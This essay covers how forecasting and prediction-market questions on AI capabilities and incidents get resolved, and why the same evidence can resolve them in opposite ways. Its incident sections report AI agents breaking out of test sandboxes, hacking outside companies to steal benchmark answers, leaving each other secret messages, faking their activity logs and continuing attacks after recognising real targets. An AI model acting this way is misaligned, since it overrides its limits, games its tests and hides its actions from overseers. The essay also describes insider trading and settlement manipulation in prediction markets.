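Once the leading models all score near the top of a test, though, developers stop reporting the result, and the test's maintainers may publish a harder version under a similar name. A question that names the old version then has no source of new results, much like the contests and benchmarks behind the Metaculus questions that ended without an answer. Errors in the answer key also limit the score. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores about 96%, and only a model that has learned the mistakes could pass a threshold of 97%.

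A model may have learned the answers to a test, because test questions spread across the web and end up in training data. If it has memorised a share c of the test and would get a share s of the rest right, it scores c + (1 − c)s. A model that can solve 60% of such tasks but has memorised a quarter of the test scores 70%. An official who suspected this could calculate the true figure only by guessing c.

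The test settings can matter even more. Suppose a model solves each task 30% of the time. If the tester allows five attempts per task and counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model scores 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The gain is smaller on real tests because the model fails some tasks every time, but two honest testers can still publish very different scores for the same model.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and the two had used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems, which Epoch disclosed only after the benchmark's release. A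 question on whether o3 would pass 20% could have resolved either way without anyone reporting a false number, so its criteria needed to specify whose run counted and which version of the model.

### Evaluators and unreleased models

When an independent evaluator tests a model, the developer doesn't choose the settings. The evaluator forecasters most often rely on is METR. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

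At that pace the horizon would pass 200 hours after 2.9 doublings, or about ten months. To confirm it, METR would need enough tasks that take skilled people 200 hours, and ideally people to do them. A forecasting question with that threshold could therefore reach its deadline with no measurement to resolve it. If the resolver then ruled No, the ruling would reflect a lack of tests rather than a lack of AI capability.

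The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which sceptics and people worried about AI catastrophe looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is much closer to what a government wants to know than an Arena ranking. But a Yes also requires an evaluator to be still operating, have access to the right model, have a convincing test and publish the result. If each of these had an independent 80% chance, an evaluator would report a real capability only 41% of the time, so the miss rate m would be 0.59, which would cap the forecast at about 41%.

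Access is likely to be the hardest of these conditions to meet, because companies don't release their strongest models straight away. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on September 8, 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The proof shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The public could not vote on that model, so a market based on Arena would not have counted it.

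A market on public rankings forecasts what companies will have released, and companies decide when to release it. Staff who know the release dates can also trade on that knowledge. A regulator who wants to know what exists inside the laboratories would need a question about unreleased models, and the developer would usually be the source for the answer.

### A proof as the resolution source

A finished proof is public, permanent and either right or wrong. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture more than 160 years old about how prime numbers are distributed. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge works for Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check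 every logical step.

One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted that file. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

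Few resolvers get evidence as good as a Lean proof. If a question asked only for a Lean proof of Mathlib's statement of a problem, both error rates, m and f, would be close to zero. The resolver would still need to compare the proved statement with Mathlib's, because Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its premises, and somebody could include the hard part as a premise. Some problems also lack a usable formal statement. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, marks its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not valid targets.

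Many forecasting questions instead depend on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

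Clay's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of December 4 doesn't rule on whether formal verification alone meets these rules, though some accounts report that Clay considers it insufficient. The update calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and adds that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It also says that the principles behind the rules concern correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, which makes a prize for the Lean file alone unlikely. Forshaw reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided.

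### One proof under four wordings

Forecasting platforms have used very different wordings for questions about whether a Millennium Problem will be solved, or whether AI will solve one. The table applies four of these wordings to the Riemann proof as of December 5, 2026. It ignores the Polymarket contract's deadline, which passed at the end of 2025.

| Question | Evidence required | AI's share of the work | Answer for the Riemann proof |
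|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, next Millennium Prize | Clay announces an award | Irrelevant | Not yet |
| Polymarket, Millennium Problem solved | Clay announces an award or a solution | Irrelevant | Probably No, but open to dispute |
| Manifold, 129 conjectures | A posted proof that most mathematicians accept | Over 90% | Depends on how the creator measures work |
| Manifold, solved by AI before 2030 | A peer-reviewed paper, or a submission that Clay accepts | All of the mathematical argument | No, and publication may not change it |

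The crypto wallet Solflare carries Kalshi's contract as *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* Under Solflare's rules, a peer-reviewed paper doesn't count unless Clay has verified it. Clay waits two years after publication before considering a proof, so if a journal published the Riemann proof in mid-2027, Clay could not consider it before mid-2029. Unless Clay waived the wait, a prize before 2028 would have required publication by the end of 2025, when neither AI proof existed. An undated snapshot of the listing shows a 13% chance of a prize before 2028.

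The Navier–Stokes proof could also lead to a dispute over Kalshi's rules, which require "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". Clay's version of the problem accepts either a proof that solutions always stay smooth or a proof that they can break down, and OpenAI proved breakdown. If Clay gave this result the prize, holders of No could still argue that it was a disproof of smoothness, while holders of Yes could argue that breakdown is one of the answers Clay originally listed. The Yes reading seems better.

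 That is a guess about how people would read the clause, since nobody has yet had to rule on it.

The expired Polymarket contract also allowed a Yes if Clay "otherwise" announced that somebody had solved one of the problems. Clay's December statement refers to the announcement that a Riemann proof "had been found and formally verified", and to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled. A holder of Yes could call the first phrase an announcement of a solution, and a holder of No could answer that Clay was describing Alpöge's announcement. Under a rule based on credible reporting, Navier–Stokes might have resolved Yes within a day, because Scientific American wrote on September 8 that an AI start-up had solved a Millennium Problem.

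In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* (2025), a human–AI collaboration counts only if the AI did more than 90% of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he says that he steered the two of them towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude's share is almost certainly above 90% by lines of Lean but might not be by ideas, and the market's rules don't specify a measure.

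Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* has stricter wording that bars people from adding any new mathematical insight, so Alpöge's account points to No. The question also accepts an "officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, but the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) doesn't take submissions, so only the journal route is available.

OpenAI's proof has the same difficulty. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the paper's named author, although mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Axios reports that outside mathematicians have also questioned whether the work drew on their unpublished research.

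Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* handles credit better because it has separate outcomes for human effort, an AI model and human–AI collaboration. Alpöge's proof fits the collaboration outcome fairly clearly, but the question also requires publication in a prestigious journal.

### How the questions have fared

Few of these questions have a final answer. Clay has not announced an award, so Kalshi's contract can't yet have paid Yes on either AI proof. A Manifold question with a June 2025 deadline correctly resolved No, but its text listed "the Diophantine Equation" among the unsolved Millennium Problems in place of P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. An AI proof about P versus NP would probably have led to an argument over how to resolve the Manifold question.

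Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had an end-2025 deadline and relied on Clay to judge whether a proof was valid. Because Clay waits two years after publication, the market could resolve Yes only if a paper had appeared by the end of 2023 or Clay made an exception. Its price therefore gave almost no information about AI. The creator of Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* avoided this problem by allowing the end date to move if OpenAI publishes a candidate proof in time and mathematicians are still checking it. Alpöge's proof points to No in that market because he made it with a rival's model.

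However, the forecasters were wrong about mathematics and AI, whatever the rules for counting a proof. In November 2025, the Metaculus page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) also listed a median date of December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, from 21 forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. He allows that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026.

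For other questions, it is harder to separate forecasters' doubts about AI from their doubts about the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Some of them may have doubted the AI's ability, and others may have had doubts about journal publication or what counts as "independently", but we can't tell which from the median.

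Mowshowitz quotes a report that the price of a Kalshi contract on someone solving P versus NP before 2028 later rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. He calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks the old price was too low.

### Choosing between a proxy and the capability itself

Lean's check is unusual because it directly measures the capability in question. For most capabilities that worry governments, a question writer has to choose between a proxy that anyone can check and a direct question that somebody has to judge.

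Suppose a regulator wants to know whether AI agents can break into well-defended company networks, and the true chance that they will be able to by next year is 30%. One question uses a public hacking benchmark. A capable agent would pass it 95% of the time, but an agent that can't handle real networks would also pass 40% of the time. The other question goes to expert judges who look at all the evidence and get the answer wrong 10% of the time in either direction. These figures are invented, and with them the two questions compare as follows:

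| | Benchmark | Expert judges |
|---|---|---|
| Price if traders know all of this | 56.5 cents | 34 cents |
| Chance of the capability after a Yes | 50% | 79% |
| Chance of the capability after a No | 3% | 5% |

The benchmark would produce fewer disputes, but its market price overstates the danger by almost a factor of two, and a Yes means only an even chance that the capability is present. A No is about as informative as the judges' No. An easily checked proxy can therefore be good for ruling a capability out but poor for showing that it has arrived, provided that a capable system would nearly always pass. If developers keep their best models away from the test, the proxy can't reliably rule the capability out either.

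The comparison also changes over time. If developers train their models on similar tasks, weaker agents pass more often. When 70% of them pass instead of 40%, a Yes raises the probability of the real capability only from 30% to 37%. This can happen even if the criteria and the resolver stay the same and the price still accurately forecasts the test result. Somebody has to keep checking how well success on the test predicts success on real networks, and traders have no reason to do it because their contracts pay out on the test result.

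## Resolving questions about AI incidents

People can rerun a benchmark if a score looks doubtful, but an AI incident happens once, usually on a private network. Before a resolver hears of it, someone has to notice the damage, someone who knows about it has to make it public, and investigators have to trace it to an AI system. The resolver then has to judge it serious enough to meet the criteria. If any of these steps fails, the question can resolve No even though an incident occurred.

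### How the escaped-agent hacks came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, on a network that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

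Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On July 16 it announced a break-in involving more than 17,000 automated actions and said this matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had predicted, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Between the two announcements, the public evidence supported a Yes on whether an AI agent had hacked a company, but not on whether an OpenAI agent had.

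OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

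In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and gave the model a security company's credentials. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

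Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had disclosed its own case, and without that search the two break-ins might never have become public.

Traders who agree on the facts of an incident could also disagree about its cause. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Suppose a contract depended on whether an AI system would attack a company "without human instruction". A trader holding No could point out that people had told Claude to break into something and had wrongly told it that nothing was real. One holding Yes could answer that Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on.

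As for severity, neither company's disclosure mentions an injury or puts a dollar figure on the damage.

### Incidents that surface after the deadline

The April incident became public on July 30, three to four months after it happened. A question on whether an AI agent would hack an outside organisation in the first half of 2026 could therefore have resolved No on July 1, even if the resolver made no error and nobody disputed the result.

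Such delays raise the miss rate m even if every incident eventually becomes public. Suppose that incidents happen at random times, once a year on average, and always become public three and a half months later. The chance of at least one in a calendar year is 63%. A resolver who rules on December 31 knows only about incidents from the first eight and a half months, so the chance of a Yes is 51%, and m is 0.2. If half of all incidents also never become public, the chance of a Yes drops to 30%, and m rises to 0.53.

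A separate deadline for evidence, which the Strategy bitcoin contract lacked, would allow incidents disclosed late to count, but not those kept hidden. If that deadline were six months after the end of the year, the chance of a Yes in the second case would rise from 30% to 39%, still well short of 63%.

### Five definitions of an incident

A question writer can borrow a definition of an AI incident from a public database or a law. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported collection of cases, has the lowest threshold for inclusion. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies. Because an allegation is enough, an entry doesn't establish that the harm happened or that AI caused it.

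The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's monitor finds cases in the news and uses AI to summarise them. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views.

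Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

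The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act's four harms don't include cybersecurity breaches, so people could dispute how to resolve a question that refers only to a "serious incident under EU rules".

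California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
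- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be involved in certain ways, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

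New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies these four kinds of incident almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The main difference is the reporting deadline. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), whereas California allows 15 days from discovery.

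| Definition | Who reports, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with no deadline | Every entry |
| OECD incident or hazard | Nobody has to; the monitor collects news | Every entry |
| EU serious incident | The developer tells the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing, unless the developer or the Commission chooses to speak |
| California critical safety incident | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | An anonymised yearly summary, due from January 2027 |
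| New York critical safety incident | The developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | An anonymised yearly summary, due from January 2028 |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Legislators can change a definition while a contract is still trading. New York's RAISE Act covered more kinds of incidents before it was amended. A spokesman for its author told the San Francisco Public Press that it could cover "events that haven't yet led to harm", and the National Law Review lists "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" among the original triggers. The governor signed the narrower version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anyone who had bet in January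 on a reportable incident under the act in 2027 would have held a contract on a much rarer event by April. California's definition may become broader, since OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Whether the hacks count

Suppose a contract on the question "Will there be a serious AI incident by July 31, 2026?" had used one of these definitions. All the disclosed hacks happened before that date, so the answer would depend only on the definition and the available evidence.

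Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the answer is clearly Yes. The allegation alone would have been enough on July 16, when Hugging Face reported its attacker.

The OECD's definition also supports resolving the question Yes. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says the monitor listed the case because a malfunction "directly caused" the unauthorised access, which fits an incident better than a hazard. It traces the malfunction to the misconfigured test environment. The OECD's definition covers the development and use of AI as well as malfunctions, so a trader would have a weak case for objecting that people had made the mistake and the AI system had worked as designed.

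California's answer for the OpenAI hack is No. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these.

It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. It covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a report on the hack. Mission Local writes that, according to METR, the agents had left each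 other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

A resolver who applied the law's wording to that report could defend a Yes, at least if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A resolver who followed the state's statement, which Snow made before the report came out, would answer No. A contract that refers to SB 53 therefore needs to specify whether the law's text or the agency's view decides the answer.

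The EU's answer is still unsettled. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. But act legal describes the code's reporting duties as applying throughout a model's life, including before release.

If the Act applies, someone still has to decide whether one of the four harms occurred. The database that Opus 4.7 reached might have held personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in EU law, but Anthropic hasn't said what was in it or whose it was. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The Commission has drafted guidance on them, but another law firm, Freshfields, points out that the draft covers only "high-risk" AI systems, not the separate duty on general-purpose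 models.

The AI Office judged the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

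Even a formal investigation might not resolve the contract's question. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission could fine a company for that without ruling on whether a "serious incident" took place.

| Definition | Answer for the hacks | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | July 16 for OpenAI's, July 30 for Anthropic's |
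| OECD incident | Yes, with a weak objection | The same dates |
| EU serious incident | Undecided | 2027 at the earliest, possibly never |
| California, the agency's view | No for OpenAI's | August 10 |
| California, the law's text | Arguable for OpenAI's, probably No for Anthropic's | Late August, with the outside report |
| New York, as amended | As for California's text, but not yet in force | No official answer for 2026 |
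| New York, as first passed | Probably Yes, but never in force | No official answer |

The price of a contract on "a serious AI incident" could therefore reasonably be near 100 cents or near zero on the same evidence. An official who wants early warning would probably count an escape that ended in four break-ins as serious. The two databases come closest to what that official needs, although they also include many minor events. California's definition is useful for forecasting catastrophes, but it would have a very high m as a measure of agents escaping control.

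### Evidence that the resolver cannot see

The best-informed sources under these laws are confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the AI Office to confidentiality. A developer could, for example, report a critical safety incident to California on December 20 without anyone announcing it. A market on whether any developer will file such a report by the end of the year should then resolve Yes, but its resolver would find no evidence of the report and presumably choose No. A few people at the company and the agency would know about the report, and some of them might be tempted to trade.

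California's yearly summary could resolve some questions about AI incidents. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due to the Legislature on January 1, 2027. Because the law calls for "anonymized and aggregated" information, the summary could settle whether the agency had reviewed at least one incident, but probably not whether OpenAI had reported one.

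A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that events fell below the threshold, or that developers failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but only as much as the company allows. In October 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

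A panel that had read only the public report would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly. Developers notice incidents through monitoring, so a panel that overestimates it will also treat a year without disclosures as stronger evidence that no incidents occurred than it is.

According to Mission Local, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study records from only 18 days, June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A resolver who had treated the review as a full list of what OpenAI's agents did would have missed that incident.

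A contract can resolve on a reviewer's published verdict while the evidence stays secret, but traders then can't check the ruling. To be useful, such a question should specify what the reviewer may examine and over what period, and should distinguish finding no incident from having no access.

### What a rising count shows

The answer to a question about how many incidents will occur depends on what counts as one incident, though such questions look more informative than Yes/No questions. Anthropic's disclosure describes three incidents in six test runs, and the OECD's monitor covers them all in one entry. The OpenAI case could count as one attack on Hugging Face, as about 700 incidents if each participating agent is counted, or as five or more break-ins, since OpenAI later found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. A market on whether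 2026 would see "more than five" such incidents could therefore resolve either way.

A reporting law can raise the forecast probability of an incident even while it makes incidents rarer, and it can also raise the public count of incidents. If real incidents fall from 40 to 30 in a year while the reported share rises from 10% to 40%, the public count rises from 4 to 12.

The 2026 disclosures show how quickly the reported share can change. A chart by date of disclosure would show nothing from Anthropic's tests until July 30 and then three incidents at once, the earliest from April. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean nothing had happened there. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's.

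One way to estimate how many incidents go unnoticed is to compare two groups who could each have noticed the same event. Of the three victims for which we publicly know whether they noticed the intrusion, Hugging Face did and the two that Anthropic reached did not. If victims in general notice a third of such intrusions, a count based on their reports would have to be multiplied by three. But three cases are far too few to rely on, since they are consistent with any share from about 1% to 91%.

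A rate would be easier to compare across years than a total. Anthropic found problems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated the same search on similar tests in 2027, a change in that rate would be evidence about its models and test environments. A forecasting question could use that rate, provided that Anthropic commits in advance to the search and to publishing the result. The question would cover only one company's tests, and Anthropic would be both its subject and the source of the data.

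Incident totals for 2026 and 2027 will be especially hard to compare. New York's reporting duty begins on January 1, 2027, the day California's first summary is due, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. A question on whether reported incidents will rise in 2027 is therefore partly a forecast of how well these new offices work. Its criteria could separate changes in incidents from changes in reporting by counting incidents by the date they happened, using only sources that existed in both years, and allowing several months after each year for late disclosures.

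## Traders and companies that can influence the result

A developer that discovers an incident knows about it before the public does and usually decides when to announce it. Anyone at the company with a trading account could bet on the announcement at little risk. Besides trading on inside knowledge, there are three other ways to profit from a market without forecasting well. People can cause or prevent the event, influence the resolution (by buying token votes or by changing what the resolution source reports), or move the price to sway those who read it.

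### Trading on inside knowledge

In 2026 an OpenAI executive told staff that the company had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired's report, adds that OpenAI did not describe the trades. The data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before together bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

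Unusual Whales looks for new accounts and large bets, so it will also flag some lucky newcomers. Luck is a poor explanation for 13 new accounts choosing the same side within 40 hours, though one well-informed person could own all 13 wallets. Other cases involve less money. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

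In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Google engineer bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket using confidential company data and made about $1.2 million. Those bets were on search trends, not AI models, but people inside AI companies have similar access to launch dates and test scores.

Nobody knows how common such trading is. The legal scholars Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir screened more than 210,000 wallet-market pairs on Polymarket and estimated that suspicious trades had earned $143 million. According to *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026), these trades won nearly 70% of the time. Part of that success rate comes from the screen itself, which treats profit as one of its warning signs.

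*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a measure for a single market that divides the price change before the news by the whole change from opening to resolution. If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 just before the announcement and resolves Yes, the score is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.5. A high score shows that traders priced in the news early, but good forecasters could produce the same pattern without a leak.

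Hong quotes Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, as saying of insiders that "you want them trading" because "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions". This argument is weaker for AI incidents because insider trades can also mislead officials. An employee who knows that the company will disclose an incident next week buys Yes, which gives officials a few days' warning. But an employee who knows that the company will keep the incident secret buys No, because the resolver will find no evidence, and the price falls even though an incident has happened. Employees who can trade also have a reason to keep quiet until they have finished buying.

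Prediction markets initially indicated they would welcome informed traders but now oppose insider trading, according to Gizmodo. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. In one case, Kalshi fined a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of trades, Fortune (2026) reported. To catch campaign staff who bet on elections, Kalshi compares traders' names with public lists of salaried workers. AI companies don't publish such lists, so an exchange would need their help to run the same check.

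### Causing or preventing the event

Polymarket listed a contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 Flash by December 15, 2025. The rules, reproduced on the tracking site Struct, required Google to announce a product with exactly that name and open it to the general public. They also made Google's own information the main source for resolving the contract. Google therefore controlled the release date, the product's name, who could use it and the main evidence for the result. About 1,170 traders exchanged $2 million on the contract.

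A large company would hardly reschedule a launch to win part of $2 million, but one of its employees might try to delay it. Somebody who holds N shares bought at price q, and can bring about the outcome at a personal cost C, gains by doing so if

N(1 − q) > C.

Suppose an engineer could delay a launch past the deadline by reporting a last-minute fault, and would accept the risk of dismissal for $50,000. With 100,000 No shares bought at 20 cents each, the engineer would gain $80,000 from the delay. With 25,000 shares, the gain would be only $20,000, too little for the engineer to take the risk.

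A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten worried that people who control events would profit most by doing something surprising. Another replied that traders would allow for this, so there would be less profit to make. The reply is right, but their doing so makes the market less accurate. In the engineer's case, No would have to cost at least 50 cents before buying 100,000 shares stopped being tempting, even if the launch was otherwise almost certain to happen on time.

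Some political candidates have bet on results they could influence. Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. In June 2026, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that federal authorities were investigating whether former congressman George Santos had illegally bet against his own actions.

Few people would cause a serious AI incident for the sums they could now win on prediction markets, given the criminal penalties. Preventing a Yes resolution is much easier. A developer can leave a benchmark unrun, postpone a release or disclose an incident after the deadline, and each may be legal and have an ordinary business explanation. An employee who holds No shares and helps decide when to disclose an incident could profit from a week's delay that nobody would find suspicious.

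### Pushing the price that settles a contract

The best measurements of traders influencing a resolution source come from bitcoin markets. Polymarket's five-minute Up contracts pay out if bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how a trader can buy Up, then buy bitcoin in the final seconds to push its price above the starting level. The trader may lose a little on the bitcoin trade but collects the full payout on the contract.

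Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, a large bitcoin exchange, before and after the contract launched in February 2026. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period, relative to the rest of the period, rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract's outcome was still in doubt as when traders had already settled on a winner. In the doubtful periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. A move caused by real news would not normally reverse so quickly.

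They then labelled the 10% of periods with the largest surges (1,613 of 16,073) as manipulated. When the surge went against a side that traders had priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The 821 wallets they classed as manipulators made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

The evidence of manipulation is stronger than the dollar figure. A wallet had to make at least $2,000 in the manipulated periods to count as a manipulator, so the group probably includes some people who were just lucky. Dai and colleagues tested the main innocent explanation, that professional traders were buying bitcoin to offset the risk on contracts they had sold. A contract priced near zero or near a dollar barely responds to bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost no risk to offset, yet surges overturned many contracts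 at those prices.

Fifteen-minute contracts showed little sign of manipulation. The final surge rose by only 7%, and the price did not reverse. Over a longer period the price has more time to move away from its starting level, so a push of a given size changes the result less often. However, this comparison used data from before the five-minute contract launched, when traders may not yet have discovered this form of manipulation.

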